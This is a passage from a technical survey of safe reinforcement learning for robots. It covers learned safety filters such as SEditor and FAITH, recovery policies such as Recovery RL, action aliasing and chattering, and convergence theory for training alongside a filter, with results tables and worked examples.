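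Yu and colleagues tested SEditor on twelve navigation tasks and two racing tasks, with a target of one violation per 2,000 steps. They scored each agent on its task performance relative to an unconstrained agent, with a deduction if violations exceeded the target. SEditor averaged 1.10, while the best competitor, a single policy with a double-sized network and an adjustable safety penalty, averaged 0.67. In some navigation tasks, SEditor had up to 200 times fewer violations than the unconstrained agent and succeeded about as often. After longer training on the navigation tasks, the scores were 1.04 and 0.89, so part of SEditor's advantage came from faster learning.

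A version of SEditor that measured edits by plain distance did about as well as the original in the navigation tasks but made almost no progress in the racing task with obstacles. The editor's changes were mostly small in the navigation task that the researchers examined but often extreme on the racetrack, which may explain the difference. SEditor's violation rate occasionally swung above and below the target during training. Yu and colleagues point out that the layout changed with every episode and that neural networks can forget earlier safety lessons as they learn new ones.

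### FAITH: a learned correction with a safety condition

FAITH, by Zhang and colleagues at MIT and Amazon, also trains a network, the filter, to correct actions, but gives it an explicit condition to meet. This condition is based on a reachability critic, $Q_h(s,a)$, whose positive values predict a violation. A backup actor supplies the low-harm actions for the critic's training targets. It also controls the robot for part of some episodes, so that the critic can train on the outcomes of such actions. FAITH keeps old unsafe transitions in its replay buffer to train the critic, the backup actor and the filter.

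The filter adds a correction to the proposal $\hat a$ to produce the executed action $a$, and learns by reducing

$$\lVert a-\hat a\rVert^2+\lambda\,\max\{0,\ Q_h(s,a)+\delta\},$$

where $\delta$ is an optional safety margin. The first term discourages large changes. The second is zero for any action that the critic accepts, and grows with the predicted harm of any other action. The filter starts out by changing almost nothing, and the weight $\lambda$ increases during training.

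The weight $\lambda$ has to be large enough to make the corrected action acceptable. Suppose an action is a single number, the proposal is 1, and the critic's value is $a-0.5$, so every action up to 0.5 is acceptable. With $\lambda=0.5$ and no margin, the loss is lowest at $a=0.75$, which is still unacceptable. With any $\lambda$ of 1 or more, it is lowest at 0.5, the nearest acceptable action.

The same loss also covers states in which no action is safe. Dalal's formula assumes that a safe action exists. In FAITH, if the critic rejects every action, the second term is active everywhere, and a large $\lambda$ pushes the filter towards the action with the least predicted harm. The predicted harm of the action that minimises the loss exceeds the lowest possible value by at most

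$$\frac{(\text{width of the action range})^2}{\lambda},$$

because the filter could always have picked the least harmful action, and picking another can save no more than the squared width on the first term. For a range from −1 to 1 and $\lambda=100$, the excess is at most 0.04. A trained network only approximates this minimum, and the critic's prediction of harm may itself be wrong.

The task policy learns only from reward, in the environment as modified by the filter. Zhang and colleagues use a theorem from *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) to show that this sacrifices no performance if the filter is perfect, meaning that it always keeps the system safe and never changes a safe action. They state that this result does not guarantee the same for the learned filter, which only approximates a perfect one.

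### How well FAITH worked

The largest test used a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints that had to stay out of protected areas, such as the space around a person. In the Walking-Avoid task, it also had to walk at a given speed. FAITH kept the robot out of the protected areas in 99.95% of 4,096 runs, compared with 80.37% for a robot without a filter, and the filtered robot earned 97% of the unfiltered robot's reward.

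An existing type of filter, which uses a hand-written safety rule and treats the robot's body as a simple moving object, performed nearly as well as FAITH. At one setting it matched FAITH's safety rate but earned 8% less reward. At another it earned almost exactly the same reward with a safety rate of 99.71%, or about 12 unsafe runs compared with about 2 for FAITH.

In the Push-Avoid task, the robot was also shoved at the start of each run. With FAITH, 85.45% of runs were safe, compared with 84.52% with the best hand-written filter and 21.53% with no filter. FAITH's reward was about 30% lower than the other filters' because it sometimes let the robot lose its balance and fall away from the protected area. Falling did not count as unsafe, since the task was to protect people. In runs where every method failed, the robot went an average of 0.153 metres into the protected area with FAITH and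 0.165 to 0.175 metres with the other filters, but results varied too much between runs for this gap to be strong evidence that FAITH does better. The researchers also showed both kinds of response on a real humanoid, with boxes in place of a person, but collected no safety statistics there.

Two smaller tasks show which parts of the design matter. In the first, an object on a line must stay between −1 and 1, although the reward is highest at −2 and 2. The second, Car-Circle, is a driving task. For each training run, the researchers used separate test runs to pick the safest of three late versions of the agent. This selection tends to raise the safety rate of every method.

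| Version of FAITH | Safe runs, object on a line | Safe runs, Car-Circle | Reward, Car-Circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 100% | 100% | 19.2 |
| Task policy trained without the filter's corrections | 97.5% | 98.4% | 9.0 |
| No episodes with the backup actor in control | 83.9% | 97.7% | 18.2 |
| Quarter of the maximum safety weight | 0.01% | 95.3% | 19.0 |
| New task policy trained with the finished filter | 99.98% | 100% | 18.5 |
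| Search over 1,025 sampled actions instead of the filter | 100% | 96.9% | 18.8 |

The reward in Car-Circle fell by more than half when the task policy could not learn how the filter would change its actions. The collapse with a quarter of the safety weight is the same failure as in the one-number example above, where the filter corrects the action but not by enough to bring it into the safe range. The search was 18 times slower than the filter and no safer. In these two tasks, a new task policy did about as well with the finished filter as the policy that had learned alongside it, so the filter did not depend on the policy it was trained with.

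### Two ways to train through a correction

A task policy trained without a safety filter does not learn to adjust to the filter's corrections. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) describes controllers that repeatedly propose actions that would cross a limit, and the filter's repeated interventions make the motion jerky. In tests with a small drone, a policy trained with the filter followed its path more smoothly than one that had the filter added only after training.

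*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways to include the correction in training. One is to treat the correction as part of the environment, so the task policy's critic rates the *proposed* action and has to learn from experience what the correction does to it. This requires no changes to the learning algorithm, and both FAITH and *Recovery RL* train their task policies this way.

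The correction can also be the last step of the policy. The critic then rates the corrected action, and the program differentiates through the correction to find how a small change in the proposed action would change the corrected one. SEditor takes this approach, training its task policy on the value of the edited action.

Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable return is the same with both methods. Even the individual training updates are identical for algorithms that sample actions from a learned distribution and whose critic estimates only the value of states. The methods differ when the policy gives one action per state and the critic estimates the value of actions.

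### Action aliasing

Action aliasing occurs when a correction turns many unsafe proposals into the same safe action. In the earlier example with $g=(2,1)$ and a limit of 2, the layer changes $(1,1)$, $(1.4,\,1.2)$ and $(3,\,2)$ to $(0.6,\,0.8)$. It also does this to every other proposal on the ray from $(0.6,\,0.8)$ in the direction of $g$.

If the correction is part of the environment, all these proposals lead to the same next state and reward, so an accurate critic gives them all the same value. The actor learns by moving towards higher values, but the value is constant along this line, so learning does not push a proposal of $(3,\,2)$ back towards the safe range. Markgraf and colleagues call this a flat-lining critic. An inaccurate critic may have some slope there by accident, which can help the policy escape.

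If the correction is part of the policy, the critic rates only safe actions and has no flat region. The information disappears one step later, when the program converts the critic's slope at the corrected action into a slope for the proposal. For a single linear limit, it does this by multiplying by the matrix

$$J = I-\frac{g\,g^\top}{g^\top g}=\begin{pmatrix}0.2&-0.4\\-0.4&0.8\end{pmatrix}.$$

Suppose the best action lies well inside the safe range, and the critic's slope at $(0.6,\,0.8)$ is $(-2,-1)$, which points straight inwards. Multiplying by $J$ gives $(0,0)$, so the policy does not change. A slope of $(-1,2)$, which runs along the boundary, is unchanged by the multiplication. The policy can therefore move along the edge of the safe range but cannot learn to move inside it. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that this can leave learning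 stuck indefinitely. At a corner where two limits meet, $J$ removes the slope in both directions for a two-component action.

This loss is inherent in the mathematics of the correction, whereas the flat region in the environment version depends on the critic's accuracy. Markgraf and colleagues therefore expected aliasing to do more damage when the correction is part of the policy.

### Remedies and what they achieved

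For the environment version, the usual remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward, such as

$$w\,\lVert \hat a-a^*\rVert^2 ,$$

where $w$ is a weight that the designer chooses. With $w=1$, the proposals $(1,1)$, $(1.4,\,1.2)$ and $(3,\,2)$ cost 0.2, 0.8 and 7.2, so the critic again has a slope that leads back to the safe range. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues got their best results with a penalty of this form, and Krasowski and colleagues found that a penalty for each intervention improved training.

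A reward penalty cannot fix the policy version, because $J$ still removes the same direction from the gradient. Adding the squared correction directly to the policy's training loss pulls a proposal back to the boundary of the safe range, but no further. Markgraf and colleagues propose a second critic that rates the uncorrected proposal and predicts total present and future penalties. This critic's gradient does not pass through $J$, and it can draw the policy inside the safe range if that will avoid later corrections.

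They tested all of these on a pendulum, a simulated drone, a navigation task with obstacles, and a building with a battery and a heat pump. The corrections came from models and did not change during training. The table gives average returns for a learning algorithm that chooses a single action for each state. Values closer to zero are better. Each remedy is shown with the best of four weights, which makes the remedies look somewhat better than they are.

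| Task | Environment | Environment, reward penalty | Policy | Policy, added loss | Policy, penalty critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Drone | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Building | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Without a remedy, the policy version was clearly worse in every task except the pendulum, and several of its training runs did not converge to a good policy. Both remedies improved it in all four tasks. The added loss did best in the navigation task, where the shortest safe route runs close to the obstacles and the best action is usually on the boundary. The penalty critic did better in the other three. In statistical tests, at least one of the two remedies always matched or beat the environment version with a reward penalty.

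The reward penalty had mixed effects. For the drone, a weight of 2 cut the number of corrections from 194 to 46 per episode and improved the return. For the pendulum, the same weight eliminated corrections but lowered the return from −11.5 to −45.5. A penalty on corrections changes the objective the policy is trained on, and a large one can make avoiding the filter more important than the task.

The policy version also needs more computation, because the program has to calculate how each correction changes when the proposed action changes. In these experiments, training took 3 to 12 times as long as it did with the correction in the environment.

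## How a recovery policy takes over from the task policy

A safety layer works best when a safe action is close to the proposed one. If the carton is already tipping, a slightly gentler pull may not save it, and the robot may have to do something quite different for several steps. A recovery policy learns what to do in such situations.

### Leave No Trace: learning to undo the task

*Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) aims to spare people from resetting the environment after each attempt. Its agent learns two policies at the same time. A forward policy attempts the task, and a reset policy then tries to return the robot and its surroundings to the starting state.

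The reset policy also filters the agent's proposed actions. If it earns 1 for a successful reset and 0 otherwise, its $Q$-value for an action estimates the probability that the agent could still return to the start after taking it. When this value is too low, the agent skips the action and the reset policy takes over, which is called an early abort. If the reset policy fails a set number of times in a row, someone has to reset the environment by hand.

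The filter becomes more permissive as the reset policy improves, because the agent can then return from more places. In a simulated peg task, the reset policy had to put a peg into a hole and the forward policy had to take it out. At first, early aborts kept the peg close to the hole, where inserting it is easy, and later they let it move further away. The agent learned to insert the peg from outside the hole, while an agent that practised only insertion and started every attempt outside the hole never learned to do so.

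In another simulation, a robot arm had to push a puck to a target without knocking it out of reach. The usual method uses a manual reset after every attempt. The two-policy agent reached the same reward with half as many resets, although it learned somewhat more slowly. In a simulation of a robot running on a cliff, the two-policy agent needed about a tenth as many resets as the usual method and ended with a much higher reward.

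These agents estimated the chance of a successful reset with 20 networks, each trained from a different random start, and aborted if any estimate was below the threshold. With a single network, the agent failed to learn the pushing task and still needed many resets. Even with many networks, as Eysenbach and colleagues point out, the agent cannot learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has visited that state or a similar one.

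### Recovery RL from first failures to online updates

Thananjeyan and colleagues adapted this idea in 2020 so that the recovery policy only has to reach a nearby safe state, because a full reset can be slow or impractical. They also showed the agent some failures before it started the task.

A person or a simple program produces the deliberate failures in the offline data. For a surgical robot that had to avoid obstacles, the researchers collected 6,000 transitions, 649 of which contained a failure. The data need not show how to do the task, so a robot could reuse failures from other tasks in the same environment.

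During pretraining, the safety critic trains on these data for 10,000 steps, and the recovery policy learns from them too. The researchers tried two kinds of recovery policy. The model-free kind is a network that learns to output the action with the lowest estimated risk. The model-based kind learns to predict how actions change the state, then searches hundreds of possible action sequences, each 5 to 15 steps long, for the one with the lowest total risk according to the critic.

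At every step, the agent compares the estimated risk of the task policy's proposed action with the threshold. A takeover can therefore last for one step or many, and it ends as soon as the task policy proposes an action that passes. The agent does not check the recovery policy's action this way, so the robot executes it even if the critic rates it as dangerous. In *Leave no Trace*, by contrast, the reset policy keeps control until its attempt is over.

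The task policy's store of experience starts empty. The filter's store starts with the offline data, so the critic and the recovery policy keep training on the deliberate failures in that data as new experience comes in. The critic, the task policy and the model-free recovery policy update after every step, while the model-based recovery policy updates at the end of each episode.

### Why the task policy learns from its own proposals

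When the recovery policy takes over, the task policy's replay buffer still records the action the task policy proposed rather than the one executed. Thananjeyan and colleagues call this relabelling. It trains the task policy as if its proposed action had produced the outcome.

Suppose the gripper is next to the carton, in state X. A straight pull would tip the carton, but a careful lift would get it out. The discount factor is 0.9. The task policy's critic, which estimates reward, correctly values the lift at 0.8 but overestimates the pull at 0.9, perhaps because pulling works well elsewhere on the shelf. The task policy therefore proposes a pull. The filter blocks it, and the recovery policy moves the gripper back to state Y, one step away from X.

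With relabelling, the program records that "pull" in X led to Y with no reward. The robot needs another step to get back to X, where the best estimate is 0.9, so the new target for the pull is $0.9\times0.9\times0.9\approx0.73$. This is less than the 0.8 for the lift, so the task policy learns to propose the lift.

Without relabelling, the program records that "move back" in X led to Y, which is correct but contains no information about pulling. The filter refuses every pull in X, so no record of a pull there enters the store. The estimate can stay at 0.9, and the task policy can keep proposing the pull indefinitely.

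The relabelled record correctly describes the filtered environment, where a refused straight pull moves the gripper backwards, although a straight pull does not do this in the physical world. The filter therefore needs its own store of records, because a safety critic trained on relabelled ones would learn that pulling leads safely to Y and would start to allow it.

In *SafeExplorer*, Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) accept relabelling for off-policy algorithms such as the one in *Recovery RL*, but argue that it biases on-policy ones. Their own method leaves recovery steps out of the task policy's update but still counts the effect of those steps on later reward. Their objection to relabelling seems too strong. If the program records the actions that the task policy actually proposed, and the filter stays fixed, then the filter is part of the environment in which the task policy learns,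 and standard on-policy theory applies. Relabelled steps can still add noise, because in their set-up a takeover depends only on the robot's state, so the discarded proposal has no effect on what happens next.

Some agents also learn without relabelling. Shithil and Liu train their task policy on executed actions, and their robot arm still learned to plug in a USB connector, though it had 50 successful demonstrations to learn from.

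### How well Recovery RL worked

Thananjeyan and colleagues tested their method on six simulated tasks, with ten training runs for each. In three, the agent has to move a point to a goal without hitting obstacles or walls, and it receives the point's position as input. The fourth is a maze for which the agent receives only camera images. The last two are versions of the block-pulling task, one with a second arm that moves back and forth through the workspace.

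They also trained each method three times on a real surgical robot, the da Vinci Research Kit. Using only images from an overhead camera, the robot had to bring the tip of its arm within 2 millimetres of a target without touching 3D-printed obstacles.

In simulation, the competitors were an agent without constraints and five safety methods that train a single policy for both reward and safety. Four of the five, including SQRL, used the same type of safety critic as *Recovery RL*, pretrained on the same data. The researchers scored every method by

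$$\frac{\text{successes}+1}{\text{violations}+1},$$

counting all successes and violations during training on the task. *Recovery RL* scored 2 to 20 times higher than the next best method in simulation and 3 times higher on the surgical robot, where it faced only the unconstrained agent and one of the five safety methods.

When violations are rare, a single one can change this ratio a lot. An agent with 100 successes and no violations scores 101, and one violation cuts this to 50.5. In one of the navigation tasks, *Recovery RL* almost never violated a constraint, so even a large advantage there could depend on a few collisions. The researchers also tuned the safety critic's discount and risk threshold for *Recovery RL* and used the same values for the other methods, although they tuned those methods' penalty weights separately.

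The separate counts generally support the ratio. *Recovery RL* was among the safest methods in every simulated task, and its success rate roughly matched or beat the best competitor's in all but the one with the moving arm.

### Which component failed

In the block-pulling task without the moving arm, the researchers removed parts of the method one at a time. The agent did much worse when the critic and the recovery policy were not pretrained. Its performance dropped much less when both were pretrained but stopped learning once the task began. In this task, the filter therefore learned mostly from the deliberate failures, and joint training added relatively little.

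The agent needed few of these failures. It still did well with 1,000 offline transitions instead of 20,000, and its performance fell significantly only below 1,000. If failures were as common in the smaller set as in the full one, it contained about 18 of them.

Without relabelling, the agent rarely completed the task. Relabelling changes only what the task policy learns from, which suggests that the task policy was the component that failed. This fits the example above, in which the task policy keeps proposing an action that the filter always blocks.

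Model-free and model-based recovery policies both worked well in the navigation tasks, but the model-free policy did much worse than the model-based one in the two block-pulling tasks. Thananjeyan and colleagues suspect that planning compensates for errors in the safety critic. This is plausible because the model-free network learns to choose whatever action the critic rates as safest, while the planner adds up estimates over several steps, so a single wrong estimate has less influence.

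The planner may also have done better because it had more time. In the block-pulling task without the moving arm, the model-free version used a discount of 0.75 and a threshold of 0.25, while the model-based version used 0.85 and 0.35. With these settings, the filter reacts to a failure that is certain to happen four steps ahead in the model-free version and six steps ahead in the model-based one.

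To find out where the method failed, the researchers also recorded whether the recovery policy was in control when each violation occurred. The table gives the share of violations that occurred while it was in control.

| Task | Model-free recovery | Model-based recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 83% | 86% |
| Maze seen through images | 72% | 58% |
| Block pulling | 95% | 98% |
| Block pulling with a moving arm | 55% | 27% |
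| Surgical robot | 0% | Not tested |

If the task policy was in control when a violation occurred, the critic had failed to detect the danger. This was true of every violation on the surgical robot, so improving the recovery policy alone would not have prevented any of them. In most of the other tasks, the recovery policy was usually already in control, which means the critic had detected the danger but the agent failed anyway.

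The recovery policy was not necessarily at fault. If the critic warns one step before a collision and the robot needs three steps to stop, no recovery policy can prevent the collision. The table counts such late warnings as failures of the recovery policy, so even the 98% for block pulling could partly reflect a slow critic.

A better recovery policy prevents more of the failures that the critic recognises, so dangers the critic misses make up a larger share of the remaining violations. This may explain some of the difference between 55% and 27% in the task with the moving arm.

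Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that the critic could be used to call a human supervisor when a recovery policy is hard to learn. This might work for block pulling if the warnings come early enough. It would not have helped on the surgical robot, where the critic gave no warning before the violations.

A poor recovery policy can be worse than none. Daneshmand and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot with a fixed recovery policy that took over whenever the robot strayed too far from an upright posture. With their own method, 8.7% of takeovers ended in a fall, more than 40 times the rate for a two-legged robot with a better recovery policy. They also tested an on-policy agent that used the relabelling from *Recovery RL* but not its safety critic or learning algorithm. It fell about 52,000 times during training, compared with 37,600 for an agent with no recovery policy.

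The researchers describe a vicious circle in which the agent relies on the recovery policy, keeps returning to dangerous states and never learns to avoid them. They recommend measuring how often a recovery policy succeeds before using it to train anything else.

### Back and forth at the boundary

A recovery policy that always prevents a collision can still stop the agent from completing its task. Wang, Yuan and Ren (2023), in *Learning to Recover for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe a simulated robot with an obstacle between it and its target. The task policy drives straight ahead until the critic rates the next move as too risky. The recovery policy then backs the robot away until forward motion looks safe, and the task policy drives straight ahead again. The robot moves back and forth at the edge of the risky zone and never goes round the obstacle.

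Wang and colleagues call this the adversarial phenomenon. It depends on the layout. When an obstacle is behind the robot, a recovery policy that moves the robot away from the obstacle also moves it towards the target. The researchers say the two policies then help each other and learning speeds up.

They observed the conflict in their own method, TU-Recovery ("TU" stands for "task-unaware"), which trains the filter before the task begins. A random policy first explores the environment, and a critic learns how likely this policy is to fail after each action. A recovery policy then learns to keep the critic's risk estimates low. The task policy starts to learn only after this, with the same switching rule as in *Recovery RL*.

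The shuttling therefore does not require a filter that changes during the task. It sometimes continued even after training had converged. One possible reason is that the robot has to move sideways or backwards before a detour brings it closer to the target. If the reward depends on progress towards the target, the first steps of the detour can bring less reward than staying at the edge of the zone, and the task policy may never explore far enough to learn that the full detour is better.

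The researchers also tried using the recovery policy's own critic to decide when to switch. With that critic, the agent earned less reward and committed more violations than with the random policy's critic. This result conflicts with the dead-end experiments of Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, in which a critic for the safest policy gave the agent more freedom and usually more reward. However, the recovery policy's critic produced an uneven map of risk around the obstacles, so it may simply have been inaccurate.

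Other kinds of filter can cause a similar conflict. *Filter-Aware Fine-Tuning for Safe Humanoid Whole-Body Tracking* (2026) describes a humanoid robot following a reference movement. When the filter stops the robot's hand from reaching forward, the hand falls short of the reference position, and this error makes the policy reach forward again. The motion is jerky even when the robot violates no constraint. Training with the filter does not necessarily solve this, because action aliasing can give a slight reach and a long reach into the forbidden area the same reward.

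Engineers call such rapid switching chattering. According to *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, a task policy that chatters has to learn about its filter explicitly. The penalty on corrections that helps against aliasing can also reduce chattering. When Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues raised the penalty's weight from 0.1 to 10, the commands to their real drone changed about a third less abruptly, and the return fell by only about 3%.

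### A bonus for agreeing with the recovery policy

Wang and colleagues try to resolve the conflict by changing the task policy's reward to

$$\hat r = r+\alpha\, f\big(\hat Q(s,a)\big)\,(a\cdot a_{\text{rec}}),$$

where $a$ is the task policy's action, $a_{\text{rec}}$ is the recovery policy's action in the same state, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. The function $f$ is close to 1 when the estimated risk is high and close to 0 when it is low, so the bonus has little effect far from danger.

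The dot product $a\cdot a_{\text{rec}}$ measures whether the two actions point in the same direction. Suppose $f=1$, $\alpha=0.5$ and the recovery policy would move straight back, $(-1,0)$. If the task policy proposes moving forward, $(1,0)$, its reward falls by 0.5. A sideways move, $(0,1)$, leaves the reward unchanged, and a move straight back raises it by 0.5. This gives the task policy an incentive to stop driving at the obstacle and makes going round it relatively more rewarding.

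The researchers prove that with a large enough $\alpha$, the action with the highest immediate reward in a risky state is the recovery action. But the proof requires a measure of agreement that is highest when the agent's action is identical to the recovery action, which is not true of the dot product. If the recovery action is $(-0.5,0)$, copying it gives a dot product of 0.25, while moving back twice as fast gives 0.5. The bonus can therefore favour stronger movements than the recovery policy would make.

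The table compares two versions of $f$ in one simulated navigation environment. It first shows the average reward divided by the average cost during training, over five runs, where cost measures constraint violations. It then shows the results of the finished task policies with the recovery policy switched off, over ten runs.

| Training method | Reward-to-cost ratio in training | Reward without recovery | Cost without recovery |
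|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 1.32 | 22.1 | 15.8 |
| TU-Recovery | 2.56 | 23.7 | 8.0 |
| TU-Recovery with bonus, sigmoid $f$ | 2.68 | 22.2 | 4.3 |
| TU-Recovery with bonus, Gaussian $f$ | 2.67 | 22.6 | 5.8 |

The bonus improved the ratio during training by only about 4%. On a second measure, the highest cumulative reward divided by the highest cumulative cost, the Gaussian version did better than plain TU-Recovery (1.42 against 1.23) and the sigmoid version did worse (1.05). The bonus had a much clearer effect on the finished task policies, reducing their cost by 46% in the sigmoid version and 28% in the Gaussian one, with slightly lower reward. The task policy had evidently learned some safe behaviour of its own, but only gradually, so the bonus could not replace the filter during training.

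None of these numbers measures the shuttling itself. A robot can collide less often and still get stuck in front of an obstacle, so the experiment does not show that the bonus solves the problem the researchers designed it to solve.

The bonus could also teach the task policy the recovery policy's mistakes, because it rewards agreement whether or not the recovery succeeds. If the recovery policy tends to back away from one obstacle into another, the task policy gets a bonus for proposing the same move.

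Experiments by Daneshmand and colleagues suggest that this danger is real. They also trained the task policy to imitate the recovery policy, but only on takeovers that returned the robot to the safe region. For the four-legged robot with the unreliable recovery policy, this raised the reward by 2,524 compared with the same method without imitation. The resulting reward was far higher than that of any competing method. They also tried weighting each recovery action by the estimated change in value over the takeover. This version also imitated some failed recoveries and led to lower rewards and more falls.

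Repeated switching between the task and recovery policies still occurs on real robots. In October 2026, Shithil and Liu reported that it could happen near the boundary of failure early in training, but became less frequent as the task policy improved.

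## What changes when the policy and its filter learn at the same time

In *Recovery RL*, an update to the safety critic can change which pulls the robot at the fridge gets to try. Both the critic and the task policy then train on the outcomes of those pulls. As the task policy changes, so do the proposals the critic has to rate, so each component has to learn while the other is changing.

### The training loop

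Let $\pi_k$ be the task policy after $k$ updates, and let $F_k$ be the filter, which turns a proposed action into the one that the robot executes. For the task policy, proposing action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ with probability

$$P_k(s'\mid s,a)=P\big(s'\mid s,\,F_k(s,a)\big),$$

where $P$ describes the physical environment. These probabilities and the reward $r(s,F_k(s,a))$ make up the filtered environment at update $k$. One round of joint training has three steps:

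1. The policy $\pi_k$ and the filter $F_k$ act together and produce a batch of data, $D_k$.
2. The task policy learns from its data how to earn more reward in the filtered environment $P_k$, and becomes $\pi_{k+1}$.
3. The filter trains on stored data from $D_0$ to $D_k$ and becomes $F_{k+1}$, which turns the filtered environment into $P_{k+1}$.

The physical environment stays the same, but the task policy learns in $P_k$ and then has to act in $P_{k+1}$. A critic that predicts failure under the policy and filter together has the same difficulty, because both have changed since they generated its training data.

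Standard convergence proofs assume a single environment with a single correct set of values. In the simplest algorithms, each update shrinks the largest error by at least the discount factor $\gamma$, so the error eventually vanishes. If the correct values also move by up to $d$ between updates, the error $e_k$ satisfies only

$$e_{k+1}\le \gamma\, e_k+d,$$

and it can settle as high as $d/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $d=0.01$, that is 0.1, ten times the size of each movement. The guarantee that the error vanishes returns only if the movements themselves die out.

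Some of the stored data also goes out of date. In the carton example, relabelling produced a record that a straight pull in state X led back to state Y, because the filter refused the pull. Once the filter starts to allow that pull, the record no longer matches what happens, but the task policy may keep training on it. Records of executed actions do not go out of date in this way, because they describe the physical environment alone.

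### When safety and performance can be separated

Donggeon David Oh, Duy Nguyen, Haimin Hu and Jaime Fisac prove in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that a good enough filter does not reduce the agent's long-run performance. Their theorem uses the largest set of states in which an agent can remain forever with no chance of failure, here called the safe set. An action is safe if every state it might lead to is in the safe set. A perfect filter replaces each unsafe action the agent proposes with a safe one and leaves safe actions unchanged.

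In the earlier example, advancing from A leads to B, where the agent can rush or creep. A perfect filter replaces rushing with creeping and changes nothing else.

The theorem assumes that a perfect filter exists and never changes, that the environment does not change either, that rewards are bounded, and that every episode starts in the safe set. It then has three parts:

1. The agent never fails during training, whatever the task policy proposes.
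2. A learning algorithm that converges in ordinary Markov decision processes also converges in the filtered environment.
3. If a task policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best return in the filtered environment, then with the same filter it also comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best return that any never-failing policy can achieve.

The first part holds because the agent starts in the safe set and every executed action keeps it there. The second holds because a fixed filter and a fixed environment together form another Markov decision process, as Könighofer and colleagues noted for shields. For the third part, consider the best choice in a single state:

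$$\max_{a}\Big[r\big(s,F(s,a)\big)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,V(s')\Big]=\max_{a\ \text{safe}}\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,V(s')\Big].$$

On the left, the agent may propose any action, but the filter outputs only safe ones. It can output every safe action, because it leaves safe proposals unchanged. The same executed actions are therefore available on both sides. This is true in every state of the safe set, so the two problems have the same optimal values.

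The theorem does not cover how quickly an agent learns. It also requires any conditions that the original convergence proof needs, such as sufficient exploration. Action aliasing does not contradict the theorem, because the best policy still exists even though an actor that follows gradients may not reach it.

Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated two-wheeled car. The car had to reach a goal without hitting pillars or a wall in one task, and drive fast around a circle inside a square wall in the other. They first trained a fallback policy and a reachability critic for 2 million steps, then froze both. The task policy trained for 100,000 steps in the first task and 150,000 in the second, so the filter trained for 13 to 20 times as many steps as the policy.

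Two filters used these components. The value-based filter relied on the critic's estimate. The rollout-based filter simulated the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, and allowed the action only if the car could nearly stop without a violation. A stationary car is safe in these tasks, so this check guarantees safety if the simulation is exact.

Over five training runs per task, the agent with the rollout-based filter committed no violations. The agent with the value-based filter committed some, though fewer than either of two methods without a filter. Both filtered agents matched or exceeded the returns of the unfiltered methods, and in the circle task the agent with the rollout-based filter learned faster and achieved a clearly higher return.

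These results support separating safety from performance when the filter is trained first. However, the violation counts cover only the task policy's training, not the 2 million steps that produced the filter. The simulated check prevented all violations in those counts, but the filter that relied on a learned estimate allowed some, even though it was frozen and had far more training than the policy.

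### The assumptions when the filter is still learning

A learned filter can miss a danger, which breaks the first part of the theorem, or raise a false alarm, which can break the third. For example, a filter that always blocks the agent from advancing from A removes every reward beyond B. The theorem does not bound the damage from an almost perfect filter. Even an exact critic would not make a perfect filter if the risk threshold were 0.3, because the filter would allow some risk by design.

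Joint training also breaks the assumption that the filter never changes. In FAITH, Zhang and colleagues reduce this problem by holding the filter fixed while they update the task policy. Each policy update then takes place in one well-defined environment, though that environment may change between updates.

Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, measured what happens when the environment changes in this way. Their agent knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. It counts the outcomes of its own actions, and after every 1,000 episodes a program uses the counts to compute a new shield. The shield normally allows an action if the agent could then stay safe for the next 100 steps with at least 95% probability.

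In three of five test environments, the reward fell temporarily after a shield update and recovered as the policy adapted. The first update had the largest effect. Brorholt and colleagues explain that a very different shield effectively gives the agent a different environment.

The experiments also varied how often the program rebuilt the shield. The table gives the final policy's average reward and probability of an unsafe episode over 100 training runs. The agent has to get past a predator in the first environment, avoid holes in the second, and visit checkpoints near a gravity well in the third.

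| Episodes between updates | Predator | Holes | Gravity well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | −10.7, 9.7% unsafe | 78.7, 5.4% unsafe | −2.3, 0.0% unsafe |
| 1,000 | 5.3, 4.5% unsafe | 57.1, 3.6% unsafe | 8.3, 3.9% unsafe |
| 2,000 | 6.1, 4.0% unsafe | 57.9, 3.6% unsafe | 12.9, 8.2% unsafe |

No update interval was best in every environment. Frequent updates made the final policy less safe in the first two environments. In the third they made it safer, but its average reward fell below zero. The comparison does not isolate the effect of a changing environment, because a program that updates more often also builds its early shields from less data.

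In a fourth environment, an aircraft had to avoid another plane. The agent found a mediocre route early and gathered a lot of data on it. The shield then rated this route as safer than routes it had little data on, and kept the agent on it even though a safer one might exist. With updates every 250 episodes, 12.9% of the final policy's episodes were unsafe, compared with 7.0% with updates every 2,000.

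FAITH provides some evidence that a policy can also make its filter worse. In the task with an object on a line, slightly fewer runs were safe when Zhang and colleagues trained the task policy without the filter's corrections. They suggest that the policy proposed more unsafe actions, which filled the replay buffer and made a good filter harder to learn.

The remaining assumption, that episodes start in the safe set, looks easy to meet when a robot starts at rest but is harder to meet when it starts in motion. In 350 of the 4,096 random starting states tested in the same object-on-a-line task, the object was within its limits but already moving too fast to stop before crossing them. In these cases, FAITH kept the overshoot as small as the best possible controller would have.

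Starting in a safe state also doesn't guarantee safety when the filter is learned. If the filter misses one danger, the agent may be outside the safe set for the rest of the episode. A perfect filter is undefined outside that set, and Oh and colleagues prove that no fixed policy can rule out failure from there.

### How one wrong estimate opens the path to itself

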